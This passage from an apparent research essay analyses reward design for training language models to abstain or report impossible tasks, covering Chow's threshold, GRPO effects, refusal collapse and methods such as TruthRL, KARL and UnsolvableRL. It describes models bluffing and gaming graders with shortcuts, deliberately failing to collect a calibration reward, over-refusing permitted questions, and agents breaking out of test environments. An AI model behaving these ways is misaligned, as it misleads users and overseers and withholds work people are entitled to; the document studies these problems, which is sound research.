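The limits also give people who took a deliberate gamble less reason to admit it. A pilot with a recent violation can't get a waiver either, and so is in much the same position as the "poisoned" agents in the Hugging Face incident. NASA therefore probably receives more reports of slips than of deliberate violations, and nobody can tell from the number of reports how many violations pilots don't report.

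### Skipping questions in exams

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers give people a reason to abstain, and some abstain too much. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave subjects 20 history questions with four possible answers each. A correct answer earned 1 point and a skipped question earned 0. For 102 of the subjects, a wrong answer also earned 0, so skipping earned no more than answering wrongly, and all but one of them answered every question.

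The other 304 subjects lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Answering was worthwhile on average for anyone with more than a 20% chance of being right, and a blind guess had a 25% chance. Yet men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. When Baldiga later made everyone answer the same questions, subjects got 39% of the skipped ones right. At that rate, answering would have earned them an average of 0.24 points per skipped question, even though they would probably have been wrong on any one of them.

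Subjects put their average chance of being right on skipped questions at between 54% and 62%, depending on their sex and the version of the test. These estimates were higher than their real chances, so lack of confidence doesn't explain the skipping. Risk aversion explains part of it. Baldiga also offered subjects simple bets with the same payoffs, and the riskiest bet they accepted had an average winning chance of 39% for men and 43% for women, although any bet with a winning chance above 20% was worth taking. The 2014 version, also called *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, reports that attitudes to risk explain less than half of the gap between men and women.

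People also skipped fewer questions when the experimenter described the test as a version of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The average number skipped fell from 2.87 to 1.62, although the incentives were the same. Baldiga suggests that the description may have reminded people of the standard advice to guess once they can rule out an answer.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied a direct reward for abstaining, using about 10,000 maths tests. On half of the questions, wrong and omitted answers both scored 0. On the other half, an omitted answer scored 1, and women omitted more of these questions than men did. The size of this gap varies with the setting. In the Turkish college admissions test, which penalises wrong answers, Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped more questions than men in quantitative tracks but found no significant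 difference in other tracks. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, also found that women answered fewer questions than men in a high-stakes professional exam, but the gap varied across candidates.

These results make it harder to choose an exit reward, because people with the same knowledge can respond to the same reward differently. Such differences also affect scores. Among subjects who knew equally many answers, women scored almost half a point less than men on Baldiga's 20-question test, largely because they skipped more questions. A model's score on a test that penalises wrong answers likewise depends on how readily it answers as well as what it knows.

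### What carries over to AI agents

The results that depend only on comparing payoffs carry over best to AI agents. Baldiga's subjects almost never skipped a question when skipping and being wrong both earned 0, and an AI agent likewise has no reason to stop under an all-or-nothing grader.

The results that depend on fear carry over less well to trained models. A pilot may fear for their reputation or career, which a promise of confidentiality can protect. A model's inclinations come from its training, so a promise not to blame it may do nothing if the grader still scores an honest failure report as 0. Language models may have picked up some reluctance to admit failure from the human writing they learn from, but none of these studies tests that.

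Risk aversion is also a weaker explanation for a model that gives up too easily, because reinforcement learning doesn't by itself favour a certain reward of 0.3 over an even chance of a reward of 1. A developer who sees many false stops should first check whether the exit reward is too high or the model underestimates its own chances.

People can also respond to a new option to admit failure as soon as they read the rules. But if a model doesn't admit failure in any of its eight attempts at a task, GRPO can't reinforce doing so, however large the reward. The developer then has to prompt the first admissions another way, such as by describing the option in the instructions or training the model on examples of good failure reports.

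## Training a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it to say so always

A safe exit is simplest to train on questions with known answers, because the grader can check every answer against a reference. Here the safe exit is saying "I don't know", and the gamble is guessing. A common scoring rule gives +1 for a correct answer, *a* for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A guess may earn full marks, but it may also mislead someone who relies on it.

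Suppose the model's answer would be right with probability *p*. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, and abstaining earns *a*. Answering is better when

*p* > (*a* + λ) / (1 + λ)

Researchers call this cutoff Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. If abstaining earns nothing, a penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5 and a penalty of 3 puts it at 0.75. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining raises these thresholds to 0.6 and 0.8.

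Penalizing wrong answers has the same effect as raising the exit reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention *a*, then adding λ to all three payoffs and dividing by 1 + λ turns them into 1, 0 and (*a* + λ) / (1 + λ). This doesn't change any sample's score in standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. A penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining therefore gives the same training signal as an exit reward of 0.75 with no penalty. The designer only has to choose how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it.

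### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that scoring is part of the cause. Under right-or-wrong scoring, which many tests and training rewards use, *a* and λ are both 0. This makes Chow's threshold 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest "I don't know".

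Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With one point per right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, it scores 60 if it abstains when it doesn't know, and an average of 64 if it always guesses, with 36 wrong answers. Deducting one point for each wrong answer lowers the guesser's average to 28 and leaves the abstainer's score at 60. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can work out how sure it needs to be before answering.

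Other researchers have turned the rule into a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, uses GRPO with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 1/2. In *KARL* (2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues compared this reward with right-or-wrong scoring on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and tested it on other questions from the collection. The table also includes their own method, KARL, which adapts the reward to each question. The last column shows the score under TruthRL's rule, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

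| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None beyond the original model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None beyond the original model | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
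| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Right-or-wrong scoring removed abstention entirely from both models, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. TruthRL's reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 55% to 12%, but it also halved the share of questions that Qwen answered correctly. Losing correct answers is not in itself a fault, because under a threshold of 1/2 the model should abstain on a question it would get right 40% of the time. The table doesn't show how many abstentions were justified in this way and how many were false stops.

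Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), also gives no reward for abstaining but varies the penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained models on logic puzzles and found that higher penalties made the models more cautious. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that one penalty made a model abstain too much for a while before it recovered, and that a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Chow's threshold does not predict this, since a model that is sure of an answer should give it under any finite penalty.

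### How a model comes to refuse everything

Gao and colleagues saw the same collapse with TruthRL's mild penalty. When they trained Llama with a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every sample in a group earns the same reward. Larger batches avoided the total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the many early groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores above average.

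That accounts for abstention on questions the model can't answer. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how abstention spreads to questions the model can answer, and why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent it.

Abstention starts to spread from hard questions to easy ones because the model doesn't decide about each question separately. Che and colleagues show that training would bring the model close to Chow's rule if it had an independent setting for every question. In practice, its decisions share many of the same parameters, so a penalty for a wrong answer to a hard question also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. This push toward abstaining is stronger overall when the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold, meaning that answering every question would lose points on average.

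In one of their simulations, a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.82. Answering everything earns an average of −1.475, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.225. The model can therefore get 87% of the possible improvement by refusing everything, without learning to tell easy questions from hard ones. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns 0.1, and the simulated model doesn't collapse into refusing everything.

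Once answers become rare, the training signal that could make them more common weakens. If the model answers a question with probability *P*, the gradient from the reward is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). At *P* = 0.0001, the model answers once in 10,000 samples, so training almost never has a correct answer to reinforce.

Developers usually try to limit such drift by adding a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for behaving differently from the original model. The original model answered nearly everything, so this penalty ought to pull the trained model back towards answering. But the usual version averages the difference over the responses that the trained model now gives, and those are nearly all refusals. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull contains the same factor, *P*(1 − *P*), multiplied by how far the logarithm of the odds of answering has moved.

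The table shows this calculation for a question the model gets right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 4.5 and an original model that answers 88% of questions.

| Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.065 |
| 0.01% | 0.000045 | 0.0011 |

Training multiplies the last column by the weight of the KL penalty, which is typically between 0.001 and 0.05. Both forces push the model towards answering, and both are almost zero by the bottom row. Raising the weight within the usual range rarely helps. In a model that Che and colleagues calibrated to published test results, refusing everything scored better than the original behavior unless the weight exceeded about 0.12, again assuming that the original model answered 88% of questions. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way. Computing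 the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the original model's responses, would keep the model answering some questions, but standard training doesn't do this.

When a model collapses into refusing every question, its reward curve still looks like ordinary learning. Its average reward climbs quickly from below 0 and then levels off towards 0, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer can detect the collapse by plotting the share of questions answered alongside the reward, and by checking whether the reward levels off at exactly the value given for abstaining.

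Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They followed 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so nearly all of these refusals were false stops. The researchers then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. Both results held in all three runs, which is good evidence that penalties on hard questions made the model refuse easy ones.

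A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after about 6,000 more steps, which fits the theory's prediction that a model can escape but only after a long time. However, it still answered the easy questions only 65% of the time on average. Few developers would keep paying for thousands of training steps in the hope of such a recovery.

These runs show that the collapse can happen but not how often it does. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they limited the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing. Refusals in free text remain untested. But such losses are not unusual. They calculate that at least 33 of the more than 36 models on a difficult 2025 knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, scored below zero with a penalty of 1. A developer who trained on questions that hard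 would also start with a model that loses points by answering everything, and so would risk the collapse.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, and seven are abstentions that earn 0. The eighth is an answer that earns *r*, which is 1 if it is right and −λ if it is wrong. The group's average is *r*/8, so the answer differs from it by 7*r*/8. The standard deviation is √7 |*r*|/8. Dividing one by the other gives the answer's score:

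(7*r*/8) / (√7 |*r*|/8) = ±√7 ≈ ±2.65

The size of *r* cancels, leaving only its sign, so a wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and a correct answer scores +2.65. If the answer is right with probability *p*, its average score is √7(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/2. The model therefore learns a threshold of 1/2, whatever threshold the designer chose. An exit reward above 0 doesn't change the learned threshold, as long as it stays below the reward for a correct answer.

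With a penalty of 4.5, the model should abstain on any question it has less than an 82% chance of getting right. But when the model rarely answers, GRPO pushes it to answer questions it would get right 70% of the time. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With one of each, six abstentions and a penalty of 3, the right answer scores about +1.1 and the wrong one −2.5. Training therefore discourages answering the same 70% questions once answers become common. The model settles on answering roughly once per group, so the group size, a technical setting, determines how often it guesses.

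Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation and by training a tiny decision component on top of a frozen language model, but not by training a full model with GRPO. Their full-model runs used a related method that compares rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. This method keeps the penalty intact, but the runs still collapsed, so removing the division solves only one of the two problems.

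Some training systems discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new groups until the rewards differ. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't slow the collapse either, when measured by the number of responses sampled. As answers become rare, the system has to sample more and more responses to find a group it can use.

This analysis helps explain why TruthRL could reduce wrong answers without making the model refuse more and more questions. TruthRL's penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 1/2, which the division doesn't change. Che and colleagues also suggest that carefully chosen training questions, or questions supplied with retrieved documents, may keep a model's average accuracy above the threshold. Before training, Llama correctly answered only about 41% of the Natural Questions it attempted. That is below 1/2, so its collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiment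 fits this analysis.

### Predicting which penalties are too high

Before training starts, a developer can estimate the risk that a model will learn to always abstain. If the model's average accuracy when it answers is *p* and abstaining earns no reward, Chow's threshold equals *p* when the penalty for a wrong answer is *p*/(1 − *p*). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this critical penalty with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so its critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties.

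| Penalty | Chow's threshold | Runs | Test problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of critical) | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 times critical) | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times critical) | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times critical) | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. At the lower penalties, training hardly raised that rate, even on most problems where the model's chance of success was below the threshold. At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The reward mostly changed how willing the model was to answer overall and taught it little about which problems to skip. Only the run at 2.93 taught the model to distinguish somewhat between problems. It abstained on 11% of those it had previously solved in at most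 five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others.

In that run, the model also kept answering although the penalty was above the critical value. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this as a race between two effects of training, which makes answers rarer but also more accurate. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy passed the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, and it still gave enough answers for training to reinforce. At the highest penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached at most 80% before it stopped answering.

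Their main experiments test this explanation in a different setting, where bluffing earns the guaranteed reward. A model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. If it said the statement followed, it received a reward *b* even without a valid proof. If it said the statement did not follow, it received *r* only when a checker accepted its supporting argument, which happened with probability *p*. When the statement doesn't follow, the honest answer earns more on average if *pr* exceeds *b*, which is the same comparison as Chow's.

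For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other copies with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. This gave the model no reason to produce better arguments. In nine matched pairs of runs that started with *pr* below *b*, all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing, while five of the checked runs ended mostly honest and two ended in between. Improvement during training can therefore make up for a reward that starts out slightly too low, but only near the break-even point. On the easier version of the task, runs failed at a *pr*/*b* ratio of 0.80, and all four succeeded at 0.95.

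### Paying too much, and cutting the pay later

Rewarding honesty too little can lead to bluffing, but a generous reward also has a drawback, as Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment on code shows. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a reward of 0.3 without any check. The answer "buggy", which was the honest verdict for a buggy function, earned more if the model supplied an input on which the function failed.

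The researchers trained two code models, with 3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. When the average reward for an honest attempt was twice the reward for the bluff, the trained models recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions as correct, about the same as before training. When it was three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52%, and called the rest buggy. A false "buggy" verdict earned no reward, but the large rewards for finding real bugs made the models give that verdict more often, even for correct functions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the two models agree, and the results fit the ceiling of about 2.2 times that the researchers had predicted from measurements made before training.

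A model could come to overuse failure reports in the same way. If a developer gives a large reward for correctly reporting that a task is broken, the model may start to report working tasks as broken too, even if false reports earn nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov's result is for code verdicts, so applying it to failure reports is a plausible extension. It suggests that a developer should test the model on working tasks as well as broken ones.

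Bottman and Oblomkov also propose a schedule that starts with a high reward for honest attempts and cuts it once the model has improved. The developer should make the cut when the model's current success rate, multiplied by the new reward for an honest attempt, exceeds the reward for bluffing. In the harder version of the logic task, the original model produced valid arguments 66% of the time. When it was trained with the lower reward from the start, its share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended at 20 to 47% in three runs. Another copy was first trained with a reward only for valid arguments, which raised its success rate to 77%. After the cut, three runs that all started from this copy stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78 to 82%. A test on the easier version used a single run. They didn't try the schedule on code or on abstention.

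For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a low penalty and raise it once the model's accuracy passed the threshold for the higher penalty. The maths model reached about 79% accuracy at the lowest penalty, which is high enough for a penalty of up to about 3.8. A penalty of 9.38 would be safe only if the model first reached 90% accuracy.

A low penalty can eliminate abstention altogether. Gao and colleagues trained Llama first with right-or-wrong scoring, then with a reward for abstaining. By the end of the first stage, the model never said "I don't know", so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and the abstention rate stayed at zero. The first stage has to preserve some abstentions while the model becomes more accurate.

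### Rewards that adapt to each question

KARL mixes two rewards to teach a model to abstain without teaching it to abstain always. The adaptive reward depends on all the responses sampled for a question. If at least one is correct, the question counts as one the model can answer, and abstentions earn −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use right-or-wrong scoring, which gives abstentions no advantage over wrong answers. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

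This avoided the early collapse at every batch size Gao and colleagues tried. On Natural Questions, KARL gave more correct answers than TruthRL's reward with both models, but also more wrong ones. Qwen was wrong on 24% of questions with KARL and 5% with TruthRL's reward. Under a penalty of 1, KARL scores slightly higher than TruthRL's reward for Llama and slightly lower for Qwen. Under a penalty of 3, it scores lower for both, with −7.4 against 0.4 for Llama and −46.3 against −3.4 for Qwen.

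Gao and colleagues prefer a measure called Rely, which gives most weight to avoiding wrong answers when a model answers often, and to giving correct answers when it abstains often. They report that KARL has the highest Rely score on every dataset, but in their own figures for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen scores 91.1 with TruthRL's reward and 89.4 with KARL.

KARL produces extra wrong answers because it treats a question as answerable if even one sampled response is correct. Suppose KARL samples eight responses to a question that the model gets right 20% of the time. If all eight are answers rather than abstentions, there is an 83% chance that at least one is correct, in which case KARL penalizes abstaining. When the other seven responses are all answers, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining once the model's chance of being right is above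 about 20%. That threshold depends on the number of samples and how often the model abstains, so a designer who needs answers to be 75% reliable can't set it directly. Deliberately impossible problems avoid the uncertainty about what the model can do, because no answer to them can be right.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to TruthRL's reward. For each question, it adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the score of every abstention in the group, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that were correct. If two of six attempts are right, abstaining gains 0.33, and if four of five are right, it loses 0.6. TIAR adds this term after GRPO has computed its scores. Putting it in the reward itself raised the group's average on hard questions and so weakened the signal from the rare correct answers. That version lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with TruthRL's reward.

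The adjustment changes sign at *p̂* = 1/2, so it strengthens the incentive to follow TruthRL's threshold without moving the threshold. It has no effect on a group that consists only of abstentions, and it adds to the incentive to abstain on hard questions, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent a collapse.

Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions a model should decline to answer. On Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets, measured by a score that counts both missed and unnecessary abstentions. If the methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on 17 or more datasets over a third of the time by chance. Each result comes from a single training run. The model did worse with 0.3 of the adjustment than with none or half of it, which suggests that differences between runs may be as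 large as the effect being measured.

### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. In use, the system shows the answer only if *c* exceeds Chow's threshold and otherwise says "I don't know". Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't learn there to abstain on every question.

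The reward has to be highest, on average, when the model reports its true confidence. A scoring rule that does this is called proper. Che and colleagues use the Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *c* is the confidence the model reports and *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.70 if it claims to be certain.

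The Brier score alone would reward a model for failing on purpose and admitting it, which is another form of the strategic claim of failure. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 also scores 0.79, but one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for being correct and show that it must be greater than 1. With a reward of 2, honest effort on this question scores 1.39 and deliberate failure still scores 1.

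In the simulation with easy and hard questions, the best policy answered 47% of them when the model had a strong signal of which were easy. The confidence method answered 44% and earned 97% of the best achievable score, while the model trained to abstain answered none.

The results on language models are promising but less complete. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence fell only from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05. For both models, the researchers used a small trained component to read the confidence from the model's internal activity. They didn't test whether a model learns to state its confidence accurately in words,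 and they cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

The method has a practical advantage over both TruthRL's reward and the adaptive ones because its confidence threshold can be changed after training. A medical service could require 95% confidence and a quiz app 50% from the same model. But no experiment has compared the method directly with KARL or TIAR, and none of these studies trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

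Training a model to report calibrated confidence handles uncertainty better than cheating, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If a shortcut gets past the grader 95% of the time, a well-calibrated model reports 0.95 confidence in it, which clears almost any threshold. The model will learn to report low confidence in a shortcut only if the grader can detect it.

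Abstention is harder for an agent that acts on the world. A question-answering system can produce an answer and then withhold it, but an agent that has already deleted a database can no longer abstain from deleting it. The agent would have to report its confidence before each risky step and have the option to stop partway through the task.

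## Training agents to report that a task cannot be done

When a model answers "I don't know", the grader can look up the correct answer. A report that a task cannot be done is harder to grade, because a task that no agent has completed may still be possible. Developers therefore make copies of ordinary tasks, break them in known ways so that they cannot be done, and mix them with working tasks. The grader rewards the agent for reporting failure on a broken copy and treats any claim of success as false, without having to work out how the agent got its result.

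The blogger thezvi writes in *What Happened* that one of OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face incident was training agents on impossible tasks without rewarding them for pointing out the error. Developers can instead include deliberately broken tasks and reward agents for reporting them. This can also deter agents from gambling on working tasks, as long as they can't tell which tasks are broken.

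Suppose 10% of tasks are broken, and the agent gets stuck on all of these and on half of the rest. Broken tasks are then 18% of the tasks it gets stuck on. If a failure report earns 1 on a broken task and 0 on a working one, reporting is worth 0.18 on average. A shortcut that passes 40% of the time on working tasks and never on broken ones is worth 0.33, so the agent does better by gambling. A penalty of 1 for claiming success on a broken task lowers the shortcut's value to 0.15, which makes reporting the better choice. The penalty matters less as the agent improves. Once it gets stuck on only a fifth of the working tasks, reporting is worth 0.36 and the shortcut 0.26, even without a penalty.

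### Building impossible tasks

The first difficulty is making sure that a broken task really is impossible. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, started from about 40,000 competition maths problems and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, make some of them unanswerable. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. One problem described consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, gave the average after one was erased, and asked which number was missing. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

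Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 67% for another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that were still answerable or that were broken too obviously. The still-answerable problems do the most damage in training, because they reward a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

UnsolvableRL, the method in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), uses puzzles that a program can check for solvability by exhaustive search or with a logical solver. To make a maze unsolvable, the program blocks a junction that every route passes through, then searches again to confirm that no route remains. For maths problems, a language model inserts a contradiction into a worked solution and writes a new problem to match. The same model checks the result, so the "unsolvable" labels are less reliable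 for maths problems than for puzzles.

An agent's environment often makes a task impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists coding tasks that lack network or hardware access or are far too large to finish, web browsing tools that developers have disabled or set to return errors, and questions about a missing image. Such a task is impossible only while the agent stays within the limits set for it. An agent that breaks out of its test environment may well get the network access it lacked. Rewarding the finished work would then train the behaviour that the task should discourage, so the grader has to count any success on such a task as a violation.

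### How many impossible tasks to include

Shi and colleagues call the loss of abstention during reinforcement learning the "hallucination tax". Ordinary training on answerable problems cut the abstention rate of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable maths problems written by people. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

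| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Correct on a 2023 maths competition: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Abstention rose to between 79% and 85% for the three larger models, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is far above its original rate. Accuracy fell most on the competition. On the four other maths tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 2. Some of the competition result may be noise, since the test has only 40 problems and the smallest model lost 10 points on it despite hardly learning to abstain.

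That model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. With 30%, its average abstention rate across three unanswerable test sets rose from about 15% to about 90%. But too large a share makes constant refusal profitable. A model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart earns *s* by always abstaining, where *s* is the share of unanswerable problems, and (1 − *s*)*h* by always answering, where *h* is its chance of solving an answerable one. Abstaining is better when

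*s* > *h* / (1 + *h*)

The limit is 35% for a model that solves 55% of answerable problems and 9% for one that solves 10%. At a share of 50%, abstaining is never worse, however good the model is.

None of the four models began refusing every problem, because they learned to distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones fairly well. But when 50% of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Some of this loss may come from having half as many answerable problems to train on. A designer could start with 10% unanswerable problems and raise the share only if failure reports stay rare, keeping it below the limit for the model's current success rate.

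After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. This suggests that the skill transfers to facts but doesn't show it, because a model that abstained on every factual question would do just as well. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on maths, and they would have needed to include answerable factual questions to show transfer.

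### "No solution exists" and "I can't do it"

Shi and colleagues used "I don't know" for every kind of failure. UnsolvableRL instead trains a model to report whether a problem has no solution or is "beyond my capabilities".

The first report has a right answer, so the grader pays 1 for a correct "unsolvable", just as it does for a correct solution. A false "unsolvable" costs 0.5, while a wrong solution earns 0. Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unsolvable at *p*, and would solve it with probability *ε* if a solution exists. Trying earns (1 − *p*)*ε* on average, and reporting earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*). Trying is better when

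*p* < (*ε* + 0.5) / (*ε* + 1.5)

With *ε* at 0.1, the model should try whenever *p* is below 0.375. Without the penalty, the cutoff would be 0.09, so the model would stop trying on even a slight suspicion that the task cannot be done.

The paper presents this penalty as protection against a model that rejects everything, but it is too small to guarantee that. If half of the problems are unsolvable, as the paper's calculation assumes, a weak model that can't yet tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones would earn 0.25 by always reporting "unsolvable" and 0.05 by always trying. The penalty would have to exceed 0.9 to make always trying the better choice. The experiments started from a safer position because the larger of the two models already solved 48% of the solvable problems, so it needed a penalty of only about 0.5.

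The researchers trained two models on 637 problems, 45% of them unsolvable. They also trained copies on the solvable problems alone. The table gives averages over six kinds of problem.

| Model | Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None beyond the original model | 48.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solvable problems only, 120 steps | 65.9% | 41.7% |
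| Qwen3-4B | UnsolvableRL, 120 steps | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | UnsolvableRL, 320 steps | 69.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None beyond the original model | 24.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Solvable problems only, 60 steps | 27.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | UnsolvableRL, 60 steps | 26.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | UnsolvableRL, 360 steps | 28.3% | 79.4% |

With equal amounts of training, including unsolvable problems lowered accuracy by about 3 points for the larger model and about 1 point for the smaller one. But both models became far better at recognising them. The smaller model almost entirely lost this ability when it trained only on solvable problems.

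However, the test puzzles came from the same kinds of generator as the training puzzles, so the results don't show that the models would recognise a new kind of impossible task. The maths result is also uncertain, because one table gives the larger model a detection rate of 85% on contradictory competition problems, but the averages in another imply about 63%.

The models barely learned to use the second report, "beyond my capabilities". Its reward is proportional to *τ* − *β*, where *β* is the share of correct responses in the group and *τ* is a target that rises towards 1 during training. The reward is therefore higher on problems that the model usually gets wrong. The larger model's use of the report rose only from 6.8% to 8.0%. On the competition maths problems, it never used the report before or after training, although it still failed 31% of the solvable ones.

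Training could make this report more frequent where the original model already gave it. On one graph puzzle, which asks for a path that visits every point once, its use rose from 12% to 19%. On the three kinds of problem where the larger model never gave the report before training, it still never did afterward, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce.

### Turning failures into admissions

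Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, get around this limit by adding the missing admissions to the training data. Their method, CaRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, as TruthRL does. Whenever an attempt ends in a wrong answer, CaRL also makes a copy that keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer with an apology and the model's short summary of how far it got. This copy receives a reward of 0 and joins the group alongside the original failure.

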